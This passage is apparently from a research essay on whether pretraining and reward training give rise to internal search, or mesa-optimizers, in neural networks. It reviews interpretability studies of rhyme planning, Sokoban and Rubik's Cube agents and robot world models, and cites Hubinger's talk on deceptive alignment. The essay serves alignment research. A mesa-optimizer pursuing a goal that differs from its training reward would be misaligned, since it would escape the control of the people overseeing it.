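The best-known evidence that language models have some of these other parts comes from poetry. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the researchers found features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts) for both "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line leading to "green", even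 though that didn't rhyme.

This is close to two of the parts on the list, because the network holds more than one candidate at once and the selected candidate affects the words leading up to it. But the experiment doesn't show that the network evaluates the candidates. It may have selected "rabbit" because that word was more probable, without comparing the lines that each ending would allow. The researchers also found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their tools may have missed some.

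Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define planning more strictly in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. In their definition, a model plans only if its internal representation of a later word causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning). They found both kinds in the Qwen-3 family of open models, in simple cases such as choosing "an" before "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", and only the model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" reliably.

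Couplets gave a weaker result. The Qwen models usually began the second line with little sign of a plan, then retrieved the rhyme from the first line as they neared the end. Hanna and Ameisen made the larger models switch to a new rhyme about 40% of the time by altering the rhyme features. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did, so the models showed forward planning but little backward planning.

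In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took second lines the models had written, removed the last word, and asked the models to fill it in without seeing the first line. All the models restored the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words led towards it. In one example, steering a model towards a rhyme in "-ight" changed "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light".

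The two results conflict less than they appear to because they come from different tests. A model can beat chance with only a slight tendency to prepare for the rhyme, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether changing a model's plan makes it write a context that better suits the new plan. The tendency is probably widespread but weak in most of these models.

Finding information in a network also doesn't show that the network uses it there. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to read the coming rhyme from a model's activity at the line break. The probes worked better in larger models in all three families tested. They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63% of completions in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models still attended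 to the last word of the first line. They could still have been planning, but from that word rather than from the information at the line break.

A planner would also have a problem if different parts of the model produced different answers. Some Qwen models with fewer than 14 billion parameters can compute that one dog is left but still output "there are 1 dog". Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when asked how it did this, its explanation is that it carried the one. The ability to do something can evidently develop separately from the ability to predict or describe it. A planner that relies on the description could make a plan that the rest of the model doesn't carry out.

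### Base models and tuned models

Most of the models in these experiments had already had some post-training, so their planning might not come from pretraining. Maar and colleagues tested base models, which have had only pretraining, alongside versions tuned to follow instructions. They found planning in both, though the tuned versions rhymed better.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) compared the base and tuned versions of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, on programming. They started with 60 problems that the tuned version could solve. They counted a version as planning if some internal feature pointed to a later word in the program, and if suppressing that feature removed the later word and changed both the next word and the ones in between. By this test, the tuned version planned on 13 problems and improvised on 11, and the remaining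 cases were unclear. The base version solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 that involved planning.

The failures are more informative than the totals. One problem required a formula for tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. The base model had one plan leading to the "2" in the correct formula and another leading to a minus sign in a wrong formula. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the features for the minus sign, the base model wrote the correct formula. On another problem, which involved sorting digits, the base model planned towards the wrong function and had no correct plan.

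Nainani and colleagues conclude that tuning refined the model's planning rather than creating it. This fits the idea that pretraining supplies candidates and later training improves the choice among them. But the evidence is thin. They chose problems that the tuned version could solve, so its perfect score was guaranteed, and the problems that involved planning may have been harder. Instruction tuning is also much milder than long reward training on difficult tasks. And planning the next few symbols of a program is very different from choosing among courses of action by predicting their results.

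### Why half a searcher may earn nothing

Even if search would earn the most reward, gradient descent may be unable to find it, because nearly every small step towards a searcher has to improve the score. Hubinger and colleagues thought this reachability problem might be an obstacle to mesa-optimizers, since a large part of an optimizer may have to exist before it improves performance at all.

A simple invented model shows how this can happen. Let a network choose action i with a probability proportional to

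exp(bᵢ + βvᵢ).

Here bᵢ is the network's habitual tendency to take the action, vᵢ is its internal estimate of how well the action would turn out, and β is how strongly these estimates affect the choice. With β at zero, the network acts purely from habit. The rate at which expected reward rises as β increases from zero is

Cov(v, R),

the covariance between the estimates and the actual rewards over the actions that the network might take.

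In a network trained from scratch, the estimates begin as noise. They don't correlate with reward, so using them has no benefit and training doesn't push β up. But while β is zero, the estimates have no effect, so training doesn't improve them either. A real network would rarely be stuck at exactly this point, because its starting values are random, but progress could be very slow, and in the meantime training on reward would improve the habits directly.

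Suppose that pretraining has made the estimates accurate. If two actions are equally likely, one earns a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the estimates match these rewards, then the covariance is 0.25. Raising β from 0 to 0.1 lifts the success rate from 50% to about 52.5%. Even if the estimates favour the right action in only 60% of situations, the success rate rises to 50.5%. Even a weak connection between prediction and action therefore increases reward immediately, and strengthening it increases reward further. This is the best argument that a pretrained world model makes mesa-optimizers easier to reach, separately from how much training they take to build.

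Later RL can turn a predictor into a planner more easily if the network already has an estimate for each of several actions when it chooses. A model that predicts an action's consequences only after the action appears in its input lacks these estimates at that point. RL would then have to train the network to consider several actions, and the early stages of that training might earn no additional reward.

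Hanna and Ameisen found a result like the favourable case. The Qwen models they studied with 4 and 8 billion parameters often failed to write "an" where they should have, but they had features for the planned noun. On the examples the models got wrong, multiplying the activity of these features by five made "an" much more likely. The right information was already present but influenced the output too weakly, much as it would if β were too low. The planning covered only one word and involved no reward, but the result shows that useful parts can exist in a network before the behaviour they support becomes reliable.

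### Path dependence and the three components

Reachability matters more when training is path-dependent, meaning that the route it takes affects the final model. Evan Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* discusses this. If path dependence is high, similar training runs can produce very different models, so we have to ask which structures must come first and how much each step improves performance. With low path dependence, training reaches much the same solution by any route, usually a simple one.

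Hubinger saw evidence for both high and low path dependence. Researchers who trained copies of the language model BERT further on exactly the same data sometimes got models that behaved very differently on new kinds of examples, and reinforcement learning is notorious for succeeding on one run and failing on the next. On the other hand, networks learning arithmetic may make no apparent progress for a long time and then settle on an exact algorithm. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence, but thought both were plausible and that the truth could lie in between.

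If path dependence is high, pretraining could decide whether a searcher appears, because it determines which parts are in place when reward training begins. It could also prevent a searcher from appearing by supplying heuristics that are easier to improve. If path dependence is low, pretraining would mainly save time, since long enough reward training would find the same solution. But later RL probably depends heavily on its starting point, even if a very long training run would not, because it has a small budget and often penalizes drift. The BERT results show that a shared starting point still doesn't determine the outcome by itself.

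For the case of low path dependence, Hubinger divides a model into a world model, an optimization procedure and a mesa-objective. The complexity of the whole is then roughly

C(world model) + C(optimization procedure) + C(mesa-objective).

He uses this division to compare systems that have good world models and plan well but have different objectives. The world model and the optimization procedure are about equally complex in each system, so only the objective affects the comparison. He doesn't claim that real networks necessarily divide so neatly.

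Unlike a collection of heuristics, a searcher needs an optimization procedure. Pretraining, which Hubinger describes as mostly world-modelling, supplies the world model in both cases, and the objective may be short. How easily later RL can produce a mesa-optimizer therefore depends largely on how much of the optimization procedure already exists after pretraining.

### Four views of the missing procedure

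John Wentworth thinks good search methods work on a wide range of problems. If he is right, training may need to build a search procedure only once. A method that also solves subproblems has to accept many different goals, which makes it reusable. If pretraining has already produced such a procedure, later RL only has to give it a new goal and let it control the model's output.

The interpretability results don't support this so far. Hanna and Ameisen found that separate mechanisms choose "an" and handle rhymes, and that a model can have one without the other. They suggest that models learn to plan where it reduces their prediction errors most, which would produce many task-specific mechanisms before any general planning procedure. However, the largest model whose mechanisms they traced had 14 billion parameters. Leading models are far more capable, and a general procedure might appear only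 at their level.

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, thinks a strong enough predictor might contain an optimizer before any later RL. He argues that developers can't train for a world model directly, only for a task that depends on one, such as predicting the second half of a surveillance video from the first. Early in training this produces shallow heuristics, because gradient descent favours whatever improves predictions soonest. But an optimizer that worked out the details of a scene while running could be simpler than a network that stored them all, and could improve its model of the scene faster than gradient descent would. Training that favours simplicity would therefore favour such an optimizer, though a limit on running time would count against it.

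Ruthenis admits he is unsure how training would get from the heuristics to the optimizer. This is the reachability problem again, and it is the weakest point in his argument.

The pseudonymous researcher porby doubts that such a path exists during ordinary prediction. He distinguishes models by their "instrumentality", meaning how far they take intermediate actions to reach a later goal. An agent that gets a reward only after thousands of moves has to learn a policy made almost entirely of intermediate steps. A predictor gets a score on every word, so it gains little from steering events beyond the current prediction. He thinks the two occupy separate basins, which are regions of parameter space that gradient descent cannot easily leave. Frequent scoring also rules out most unwanted goals, whereas many different goals would have earned the same sparse reward.

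He does expect very capable predictors to develop some form of internal optimization, but to use it for prediction rather than for goals in the outside world. A reader replied that imitation could lead to goal-seeking in another way, because a model that can imitate a conversation among ten clever people can produce their plans much faster than they could, for whatever goal the prompt gives them.

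David Udell, another writer on alignment, puts the pressure towards mesa-optimization in the reward stage. In his view, training on a fixed set of examples that don't involve modelling agents gives only a weak incentive for it. Taking a pretrained bundle of heuristics and training it further with reinforcement learning gives a significant one. His reason is that a model whose actions affect what it encounters next can steer away from tasks it would fail, which rewards coherent behaviour. (He calls such training "path-dependent", but he means that the model influences its own future tasks, and not that similar training runs end differently.)

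Udell's distinction between the two stages is less sharp for language models, because he also thinks that training a model to predict agents would create the same pressure, and ordinary text is full of agents. His mechanism applies less well to much of today's reward training, where developers choose the problems, so a model can't avoid the hard ones. It fits long tasks better, such as running a business or exploring a computer network, where early decisions determine what comes later.

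Udell and porby disagree less than they appear to. The barrier that porby describes exists when the training score measures prediction. When developers switch to reward, every setting of the parameters gets a different score, and training may favor the changes that the barrier used to block. A penalty for drifting from the pretrained model would preserve part of the barrier, but only as far as developers choose to apply it. So porby's argument helps explain why pretraining alone has not produced obvious agents, but it gives little reassurance about what happens after long reward training.

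Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why reward might make a difference. In pretraining, a model that fails to plan for "an" incurs a small loss on that word, and the training text then supplies the correct one. In reinforcement learning on its own outputs, the model has to continue from its mistake, so it is penalized more for poor planning. They did not test this hypothesis.

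## Planning learned from reward alone and planning learned on top of a world model

Researchers can isolate what reward adds more easily in puzzle games than in language models. They can start a network from random values, so that everything it learns comes from reward, or they can first teach a similar network how the puzzle works and measure how much more it learns from the same reward. Some networks trained from scratch have learned to plan internally. Some pretrained networks have learned far more from a little reward training than networks without pretraining, but those experiments measured whether the networks succeeded, not whether they searched internally.

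### Planning from reward alone

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one stands on a target square. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play this game from reward alone. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for moving a box onto a target, and it lost 1 for moving a box off a target and a little for every step. "Model-free" means that the network had no simulator of the game to consult and no programmed search.

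The network solved 80% of the test levels after 20 million steps and 99% after a billion. Three other designs, which had built-in planning structure such as a search tree, solved 56% to 84% after a billion steps. Each attempt at a level lasted at most 120 steps, so 20 million steps is at least about 167,000 attempts.

The network has no built-in search, but its design did give it an advantage in a game where what happens to a box depends on the neighbouring squares. Its internal activity forms a grid that matches the board, and it applies the same small filters to every square. It runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its activity over to the next move.

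Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, looking at whether a network could handle new levels, learn from limited data and make use of extra time. When they made the trained network wait for several steps before its first move, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network without the grid layout didn't improve. Networks trained on only 1,000 levels did worse on their own training levels than networks trained on many more levels did on theirs. Guez and colleagues think a larger set provides a natural progression from easy levels to hard ones. That progression matters for reachability because a network that can already solve easy levels earns some reward for each small improvement.

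The agent's behaviour could not show whether the network compared plans internally, since a complicated set of heuristics might also benefit from extra passes. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained an agent of the same design for 250 million steps and examined its internal activity with probes (small classifiers that take the network's activity as input). For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from where.

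Probes that read the network's activity did far better than probes that read the board itself, so the network had computed something not directly visible on the board. Across the whole board, the probes' predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the first route was impossible and the network replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, the routes predicted its eventual actions steadily better.

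They then tested whether these routes control behaviour. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. To change its plan, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they altered. A similar intervention on a box's route worked in 56% to 81%. Random patterns of the same strength worked in at most 34%. These results are stronger than most from language models that write couplets, where a readable plan sometimes has almost no effect on the output.

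The plans appeared early in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, and found that the copies with clearer plans also gained more from extra thinking time. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own version with only 1.29 million parameters. Six steps of waiting raised its success rate by 4.7%, and most of this benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps of training.

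Through training on reward, their network also learned to give up a little of its score for more time to compute. Near the start of some levels, it walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. The accuracy of its plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during these circles, compared with 0.60 at similar times without them. When Taufeeque and colleagues made it wait for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circling disappeared. They also trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty, and in these, standing still replaced much of the circling.

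### Whether the Sokoban agent searches

A network could plan without searching if it produced and refined a single plan without comparing it with another. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that their network did not do this. They could not find any internal estimate of a plan's value, and the network did not need more thinking time on levels where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine more positions.

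A year later, a largely overlapping group traced the mechanism and reached a different conclusion. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that particular grids of activity inside the network, which they call path channels, each correspond to one direction of movement. High activity at a square in a "right" grid means that a box on that square will go right.

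The network builds a plan in several steps. Some filters start short pieces of path next to the boxes and the targets. Others extend the pieces one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target, and they extend straight paths more strongly than turns. Walls add negative activity. If a path runs into a wall, the extending filters carry this negative activity back along the path and erase its last few squares, so that an alternative can grow. If two paths compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

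Several interventions support this account. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped the path channels from storing information between steps, the success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other channels. There are more path channels, but doing the same to a random subset of them, equal in number to the other channels, still caused a 41.3% fall. Cutting the connections between rival directions left two competing paths active at once. When they made the activity at a wall positive, the network stopped backtracking and instead planned a route through the wall. Strengthening the filters that extend paths enabled a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level. They also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks trained from different random starting values.

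Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is an example of a mesa-optimizer that acts in an environment, and so that such mesa-optimizers exist. Under the 2019 definition, they are probably right. The network represents alternative paths, strengthens or weakens each one according to whether it leads from a box to a target, and acts on the strongest. Most of these paths are only fragments of plans, but ordinary search programs also compare partial plans.

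The network's objective is harder to identify. Activity in the path channels works somewhat like an estimate of value, since targets raise it and obstacles lower it. But it doesn't represent the length of a path, although training penalized every step by 0.1 points. The network prefers short paths only because they usually connect a box to a target sooner than long ones. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make it choose the longer of two paths. So the search's criterion differs slightly from the reward, though harmlessly in this case. The criterion is also spread through the filters that build the plan, and nobody has shown that one could replace the goal and keep the same search. The network may therefore fail the stricter test for a mesa-optimizer.

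These results show that reward training can produce search without a pretrained world model. Training produced the relevant part of a world model along with the planner, because the extending filters encode where a push moves a box. But Sokoban has very few rules, and they are the same on every square, so K, the fixed overhead of building a searcher in the selection argument, is low. A network that had to learn from reward alone how customers respond to prices, or how a large computer program behaves, would have much more to discover before it could search.

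Sokoban is also easy to simulate, so a network can make many attempts at it. The network that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed in 2025 had trained for two billion steps. If each attempt lasts 120 steps, even the first 70 million steps come to about 580,000 attempts, which is more than a robot can make at loading a dishwasher.

One could find out what pretraining adds by first training the same Sokoban network to predict the results of random moves, then training it on reward and checking whether the path channels appear sooner. None of these studies did this. The closest experiment used a different puzzle and did not test whether the network searches.

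### Teaching a network the Rubik's Cube before rewarding it

Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained transformers to solve the 2×2 Rubik's Cube, which has about 3.67 million possible states, and the 3×3, which has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹. A network receives the colours of a scrambled cube and outputs a sequence of moves. It receives no updated view of the cube after each move, so it has to track the effects of its moves internally.

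The full procedure has three stages:

- In pretraining, the network reads a scrambled cube and a series of random moves, and predicts the colour of every square after each move. No move is better than any other at this stage, and the network learns only how the cube works.
- In fine-tuning, it learns to imitate the shortest solutions.
- In reward training, it makes eight attempts at each cube and gets a reward of 1 for each attempt that solves it and 0 for the rest. The method, GRPO, reinforces attempts that score above the average of their group.

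For comparison, Gupta and colleagues trained other networks without the first stage. One set of experiments used a small fixed amount of fine-tuning and a single pass of reward training, and varied only the amount of pretraining. Another used longer fine-tuning and three passes of reward training. An answer counts as correct if it solves the cube in at most three more moves than necessary.

| Cube and procedure | Pretraining | Solved before reward training | Solved after | Gain in points |
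|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2, small budget | None | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0 |
| 2×2, small budget | Largest amount | 12.9% | 37.7% | 24.8 |
| 3×3, small budget | None | 12.1% | 18.5% | 6.4 |
| 3×3, small budget | Largest amount | 38.3% | 44.4% | 6.1 |
| 3×3, full procedure | None | 14.7% | 16.9% | 2.2 |
| 3×3, full procedure | Yes | 23.5% | 27.9% | 4.4 |

(With the small budget, the 3×3 tests included only cubes at most 11 moves from solved, so those rows are not comparable with the last two.)

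In the 2×2 result, the same reward training achieved nothing without pretraining and nearly tripled the success rate with it. Much of the explanation is probably that pretraining made successes common enough for GRPO to learn from. If all eight attempts in a cube's group fail, they score the same and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. At the 0.01% success rate without pretraining, only about one group in 1,250 would contain a success, compared with about two thirds of groups at the 12.9% rate with pretraining. This estimate assumes that every cube is equally difficult, which exaggerates how evenly the successes are spread.

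On the 3×3 cube, pretraining mostly helped before reward training began. With the small budget, reward training raised the success rate by about six points with or without pretraining. With the full procedure, it added twice as many points for pretrained networks as for the others. But the pretrained networks started from a higher success rate, so the relative gains were closer, at 19% and 15%. The pretrained networks finished 11 points ahead, and they already had nearly 9 points of that lead after fine-tuning.

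The pretrained networks had also done more training in total, which could account for part of their advantage. But a third version learned to predict the cube's colours and the best moves at the same time, from the same solutions that the ordinary fine-tuned network used. It solved 25.7% of 3×3 cubes before reward training and 29.6% after, slightly more than the network with separate pretraining. So at least part of the advantage came from learning to predict the cubes' states, not just from seeing more cubes.

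Gupta and colleagues split a fixed amount of data between pretraining and fine-tuning. In the longest training runs, the best share for pretraining was about an eighth. With a larger share, the network learned a better model of the cube but had too few solutions to imitate.

### Cube knowledge, reward and reliance

Gupta and colleagues also asked whether a better world model leads to a larger gain from reward. For each cube, they trained 41 networks that differed only in their amount of pretraining, and measured the quality of each world model by how accurately probes could read the cube's colours from the network's activity. The correlation between probe accuracy and the gain from GRPO was 0.80 on the 2×2 cube and 0.35 on the 3×3. When they left out the group with the lowest probe accuracy, about a sixth of the networks, the correlations rose to 0.94 and 0.84.

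They give different reasons for leaving out this group on each cube. On the 2×2, those networks solved almost nothing, so there were almost no successes to reward. On the 3×3, they solved few cubes but still improved, apparently because they had the most room to do so. The second reason fits less well with the claim that world models make reward more effective, because weak networks gained from reward anyway. The effect on the 3×3 was also small. From the group with the lowest probe accuracy to the one with the highest, the average gains were 5.6, 4.7, 4.9, 5.2, 5.7 and 6.0 points. On the 2×2, they rose from 0.6 to 23.9 points.

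Probe accuracy on the 3×3 predicted the success rate much better than it predicted the gain from reward training. Its correlation with the success rate was 0.96 before reward training and 0.98 after. More pretraining made networks better at both representing and solving the cube, and reward training raised the success rates of most networks by similar amounts.

Finally, Gupta and colleagues tested whether the networks use the information that the probes detect. For a given cube state, they chose another that was equally far from solved but required different moves. They removed the pattern for the real state from the network's activity and inserted the pattern for the other. Then they checked whether the network's preferred move suited the inserted state. On both cubes, it did so more often in networks that had learned to predict states than in those that had only imitated solutions. The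 networks with better world models therefore relied on them to choose moves.

None of this requires search. A learned heuristic that maps each cube state to a good move would also switch moves if someone replaced the state. To test for search, one would look inside the network for the states that several different moves would lead to, a comparison of those states, and an effect of that comparison on the chosen move. Gupta and colleagues did not look for these. Their networks might search, but the measurements would probably be much the same if they didn't.

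The pattern of improvement is also consistent with either search or better heuristics. In the 2×2 networks with the best division of data, reward training raised success on cubes nine moves from solved from 15.8% to 63.8%, but hardly changed it on cubes three to five moves away. Search could explain this because looking ahead would help most on long solutions. Better heuristics alone could also explain it, because small errors accumulate over long solutions. If a network has to get nine moves right in a row, raising its reliability from about 81% to 95% per move raises its success rate from about 15% to 63%.

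The result is harder to apply to mesa-optimization because all of these networks were fine-tuned to imitate optimal solutions, found in advance by search programs, before they received any reward. Imitation taught them good heuristics directly, and reward only had to improve those. Gupta and colleagues trained some networks on cube prediction without any solutions, but gave them no reward training, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network that knows only how the cube works could learn to solve it from reward. That test would be closer to the proposal that a predictor needs only a little reward to become a planner. It would also be hard to run with a solved-or-not reward, because a network choosing random moves almost never solves a well-scrambled cube. Learning from reward is easier in Sokoban, where the agent earns a point for each box it places.

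### Good planners with partial world models

Imitating good solutions can produce an excellent planner whose knowledge of the environment is uneven. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2 on two planning problems, without any reward training. In Blocksworld, a robot arm has to stack blocks in a given arrangement, and in the other problem, packages have to be moved between cities by plane. Most versions of the model reached the goal in nearly every new problem that resembled their training problems.

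Emami and colleagues also examined what these planners had learned about the environment. Probes could detect almost perfectly whether a proposed action was allowed, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it, and could also detect whether the arm was empty. They were much worse at detecting which block stood on which, which is most of what there is to know about a stack. One reason could be that few such statements are true at any time, which makes them harder for a probe to learn.

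Some models learned from optimal plans and others from random sequences of allowed actions. Emami and colleagues stopped each model partway through a plan and checked whether it gave every allowed next action a higher probability than every forbidden one. Models trained on random sequences did so about 81% of the time, and models trained on optimal plans about 9%.

The low figure is partly expected because a model trained on optimal plans should give little probability to actions that are allowed but pointless, and avoiding them lowers its score on this test. Probing showed that the model still distinguished allowed actions from forbidden ones internally. But the gap shows that a system can plan well without its outputs revealing much about the actions it would never take.

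A better score on this test did not lead to better planning on harder problems. With six blocks instead of the three to five used in training, models trained on optimal plans reached the goal 59% of the time on average, while models trained on random sequences never reached it. A third set, trained on random sequences that never returned to an earlier state, reached it 53% of the time, though it had scored far below the plain random sequences on the test of allowed actions. Emami and colleagues suggest that such sequences cover more of the possible states. For later RL, this means that a world model can recognize legal moves well and still not support planning beyond its training data. Which parts of the world a model has learned about may matter more than its average accuracy.

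### Robots that learn a world model without reward

In robot control, researchers can pretrain a world model on recordings that contain no rewards and then measure how much less experience the robot needs to learn a task. Zhao, Scannell and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist World Model Pre-Training for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, did this for 72 simulated tasks, which involved walking and running with various bodies and handling objects with a robot arm. For each of two collections of tasks, they trained one large model to predict what the camera would show after each action. The recordings came from curious agents that explored without a task, and from trained agents whose actions the researchers deliberately disturbed.

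After 150,000 steps of experience on each task, robots that started with this world model scored about 35% higher than robots trained from scratch with two standard methods. The robots trained from scratch reached the same scores after 500,000 steps on the walking and running tasks, and after a million on the arm tasks. A four-legged robot learned to walk forward within 100 attempts.

But pretraining the world model was often not enough by itself, especially where reward was hard to find. The system learns a policy by practising on outcomes that the world model predicts, and Zhao and colleagues identify three problems with this. Practice starts only from situations that the robot has already reached, so it may never include the rewarding ones. The system also has to learn to predict reward, and its predictions are poor in situations where it has seen no rewards. And when the world model continues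 training on the robot's narrow experience, it loses much of what it had learned.

They solved these problems by reusing the recordings. The system picked recordings that resembled the current task, replayed them to prevent forgetting, and started some of its practice from the situations they contained. In some attempts, control passed for a random stretch to a second policy that imitated the recorded actions. The combination worked well on a wide range of tasks, while pretraining alone helped mainly where the recordings were diverse. Some of the benefit therefore came from examples of useful behaviour, as it may have in the cube experiments.

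A pretrained model's general knowledge may also not fit a particular real robot. *WorldSample* (2026) reports that average success on five real-robot tasks rose from 56% to 82% when a world model supplied additional training data for reinforcement learning. But the pretrained video model predicted the robot's surroundings poorly at first, and became useful only after further training on human demonstrations and the robot's own attempts.

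These systems learn faster, but they don't necessarily search. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate policy network that chooses actions directly. It uses the world model's predictions of future events during training, but not to compare options when it acts. Their results support the claim that a world model reduces the experience needed for competent behaviour, which is weaker than the claim that it makes a mesa-optimizer easier to produce.

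### Whether reward training keeps the world model

Later RL can build a search on top of a world model only if the world model survives long enough for the search to use it. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, doubts that it would survive training to the limit. In a discussion about first teaching a network to represent an Othello board and then training it to win, he argued that reward depends only on the moves, so knowledge that doesn't improve them wastes capacity, no matter where it came from. In his example, a version of Othello has a button that wins the game at once. The perfect player presses it on the first turn and needs no knowledge of Othello.

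His other example is the chess endgame database, which lists the best move for every position with only a few pieces left. A program needed the rules of chess to compute the database, but the finished database contains no model of the game and still gives perfect play in those positions. This suggests that a world model could help training find a good policy for a neural network and then disappear from the finished network.

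Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objected that real training stops long before any such limit. He also pointed out that very different networks can play the same optimal moves, some by using a world model and others by using heuristics. He argued that the direction in which training pushes a particular starting network is what matters in practice. Gwern largely accepted this for big models. He would expect a model like GPT-5 to keep most of its world knowledge if someone put it into a robot, because it has capacity to spare. He expects much greater losses when developers train a small, fast model to copy a large one for a single job.

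His argument also requires some mechanism that removes unused knowledge. Reward does not change a parameter that has no effect on the model's actions, so that parameter can stay as it was. Unused knowledge is lost when training changes parameters that are also used for something else, or when a general penalty on large parameters slowly shrinks the ones that store it. A large model with separate mechanisms for separate subjects should lose less than a small one that uses the same parameters for everything.

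The clearest evidence of such losses comes from the robot experiments, where narrow experience damaged the world model unless the system replayed older recordings. But that world model was still learning to predict, now from narrower data, so reward wasn't the direct cause of the damage. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) measures the effect of reward more directly. Its language models learned to predict the results of actions in simulated environments before learning to act for reward. When the first stage rewarded accurate predictions, the second stage changed the network's parameters in much the same pattern as if it had started from the original model. When the first stage instead trained the model to copy the correct next states word for word, the second stage changed the parameters much more. This doesn't establish how much the models forgot, but the way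 a model acquires its world knowledge seems to affect how much later RL changes its parameters.

The variety of the rewarded tasks should matter too. By the theorem of Richens and colleagues, an agent that has to reach many different long-term goals must keep a good deal of knowledge about its environment. This requirement does not apply to an agent with one narrow goal. The Sokoban agent fits this pattern, since training on reward taught it only the parts of a transition model that help it route boxes. Later RL on a wide mixture of tasks would therefore tend to preserve the knowledge that search needs, while RL on one repetitive task would not. A wide mixture also gives search more of an advantage over separate heuristics than one repetitive task would.

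A search learned from reward can also become unnecessary with further training. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a Sokoban network in 2024 and found that the benefit of extra thinking time on medium-difficulty levels slowly declined after about 200 million training steps. They speculate that the network was developing better heuristics for when to think. On hard levels the benefit levelled off, which suggests that heuristics had not replaced planning there.

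## How much reward it takes to bring out a behaviour the model already has

Suppose a pretrained model works through a problem in a useful way, but only in one answer out of a thousand. Reward training then only has to make this existing behaviour common. How much reward this takes depends mainly on how rare the behaviour is at the start. When developers penalize drift from the pretrained model, a simple formula describes the model that training moves towards.

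### The best model under a drift penalty

Developers usually measure drift by the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the pretrained model gives answer y to some prompt, π(y) the new model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximize

E[r(y)] − β E[log(π(y)/π₀(y))],

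where both averages are over the new model's answers. The number β sets how much reward it takes to justify a given amount of drift. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model gives each answer the probability

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1.

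To see why, rearrange the formula to get r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, and substitute this for the reward in the objective. The pretrained probabilities cancel, leaving

β log Z − β E[log(π(y)/π*(y))].

The first term is the same for every model. The average in the second term is the KL divergence between the new model and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. So the objective is highest when the new model is π*.

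Korbak and colleagues interpret reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as Bayesian updating, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as evidence. The penalty discourages the model from moving away from the prior, so answers that earn equal reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the pretrained model. Without it, the model that maximises reward would put all its probability on the answers with the highest reward.

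If every answer that shows a behaviour gets a reward of 1 and every other answer gets 0, the formula multiplies the odds of the behaviour by exp(1/β). For β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000, or roughly 14 bits of selection. A behaviour that starts at a probability of 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999, which become about 22 to 1.

| Starting probability | Optimum with β = 0.1 | Optimum with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
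| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% | 33% |

A modest reward can therefore make a rare behaviour the usual one, while a much rarer behaviour stays negligible under the same penalty. But halving the penalty raises even the one-in-a-billion behaviour to a third of all answers, so the optimum alone doesn't prevent rare behaviours from becoming common.

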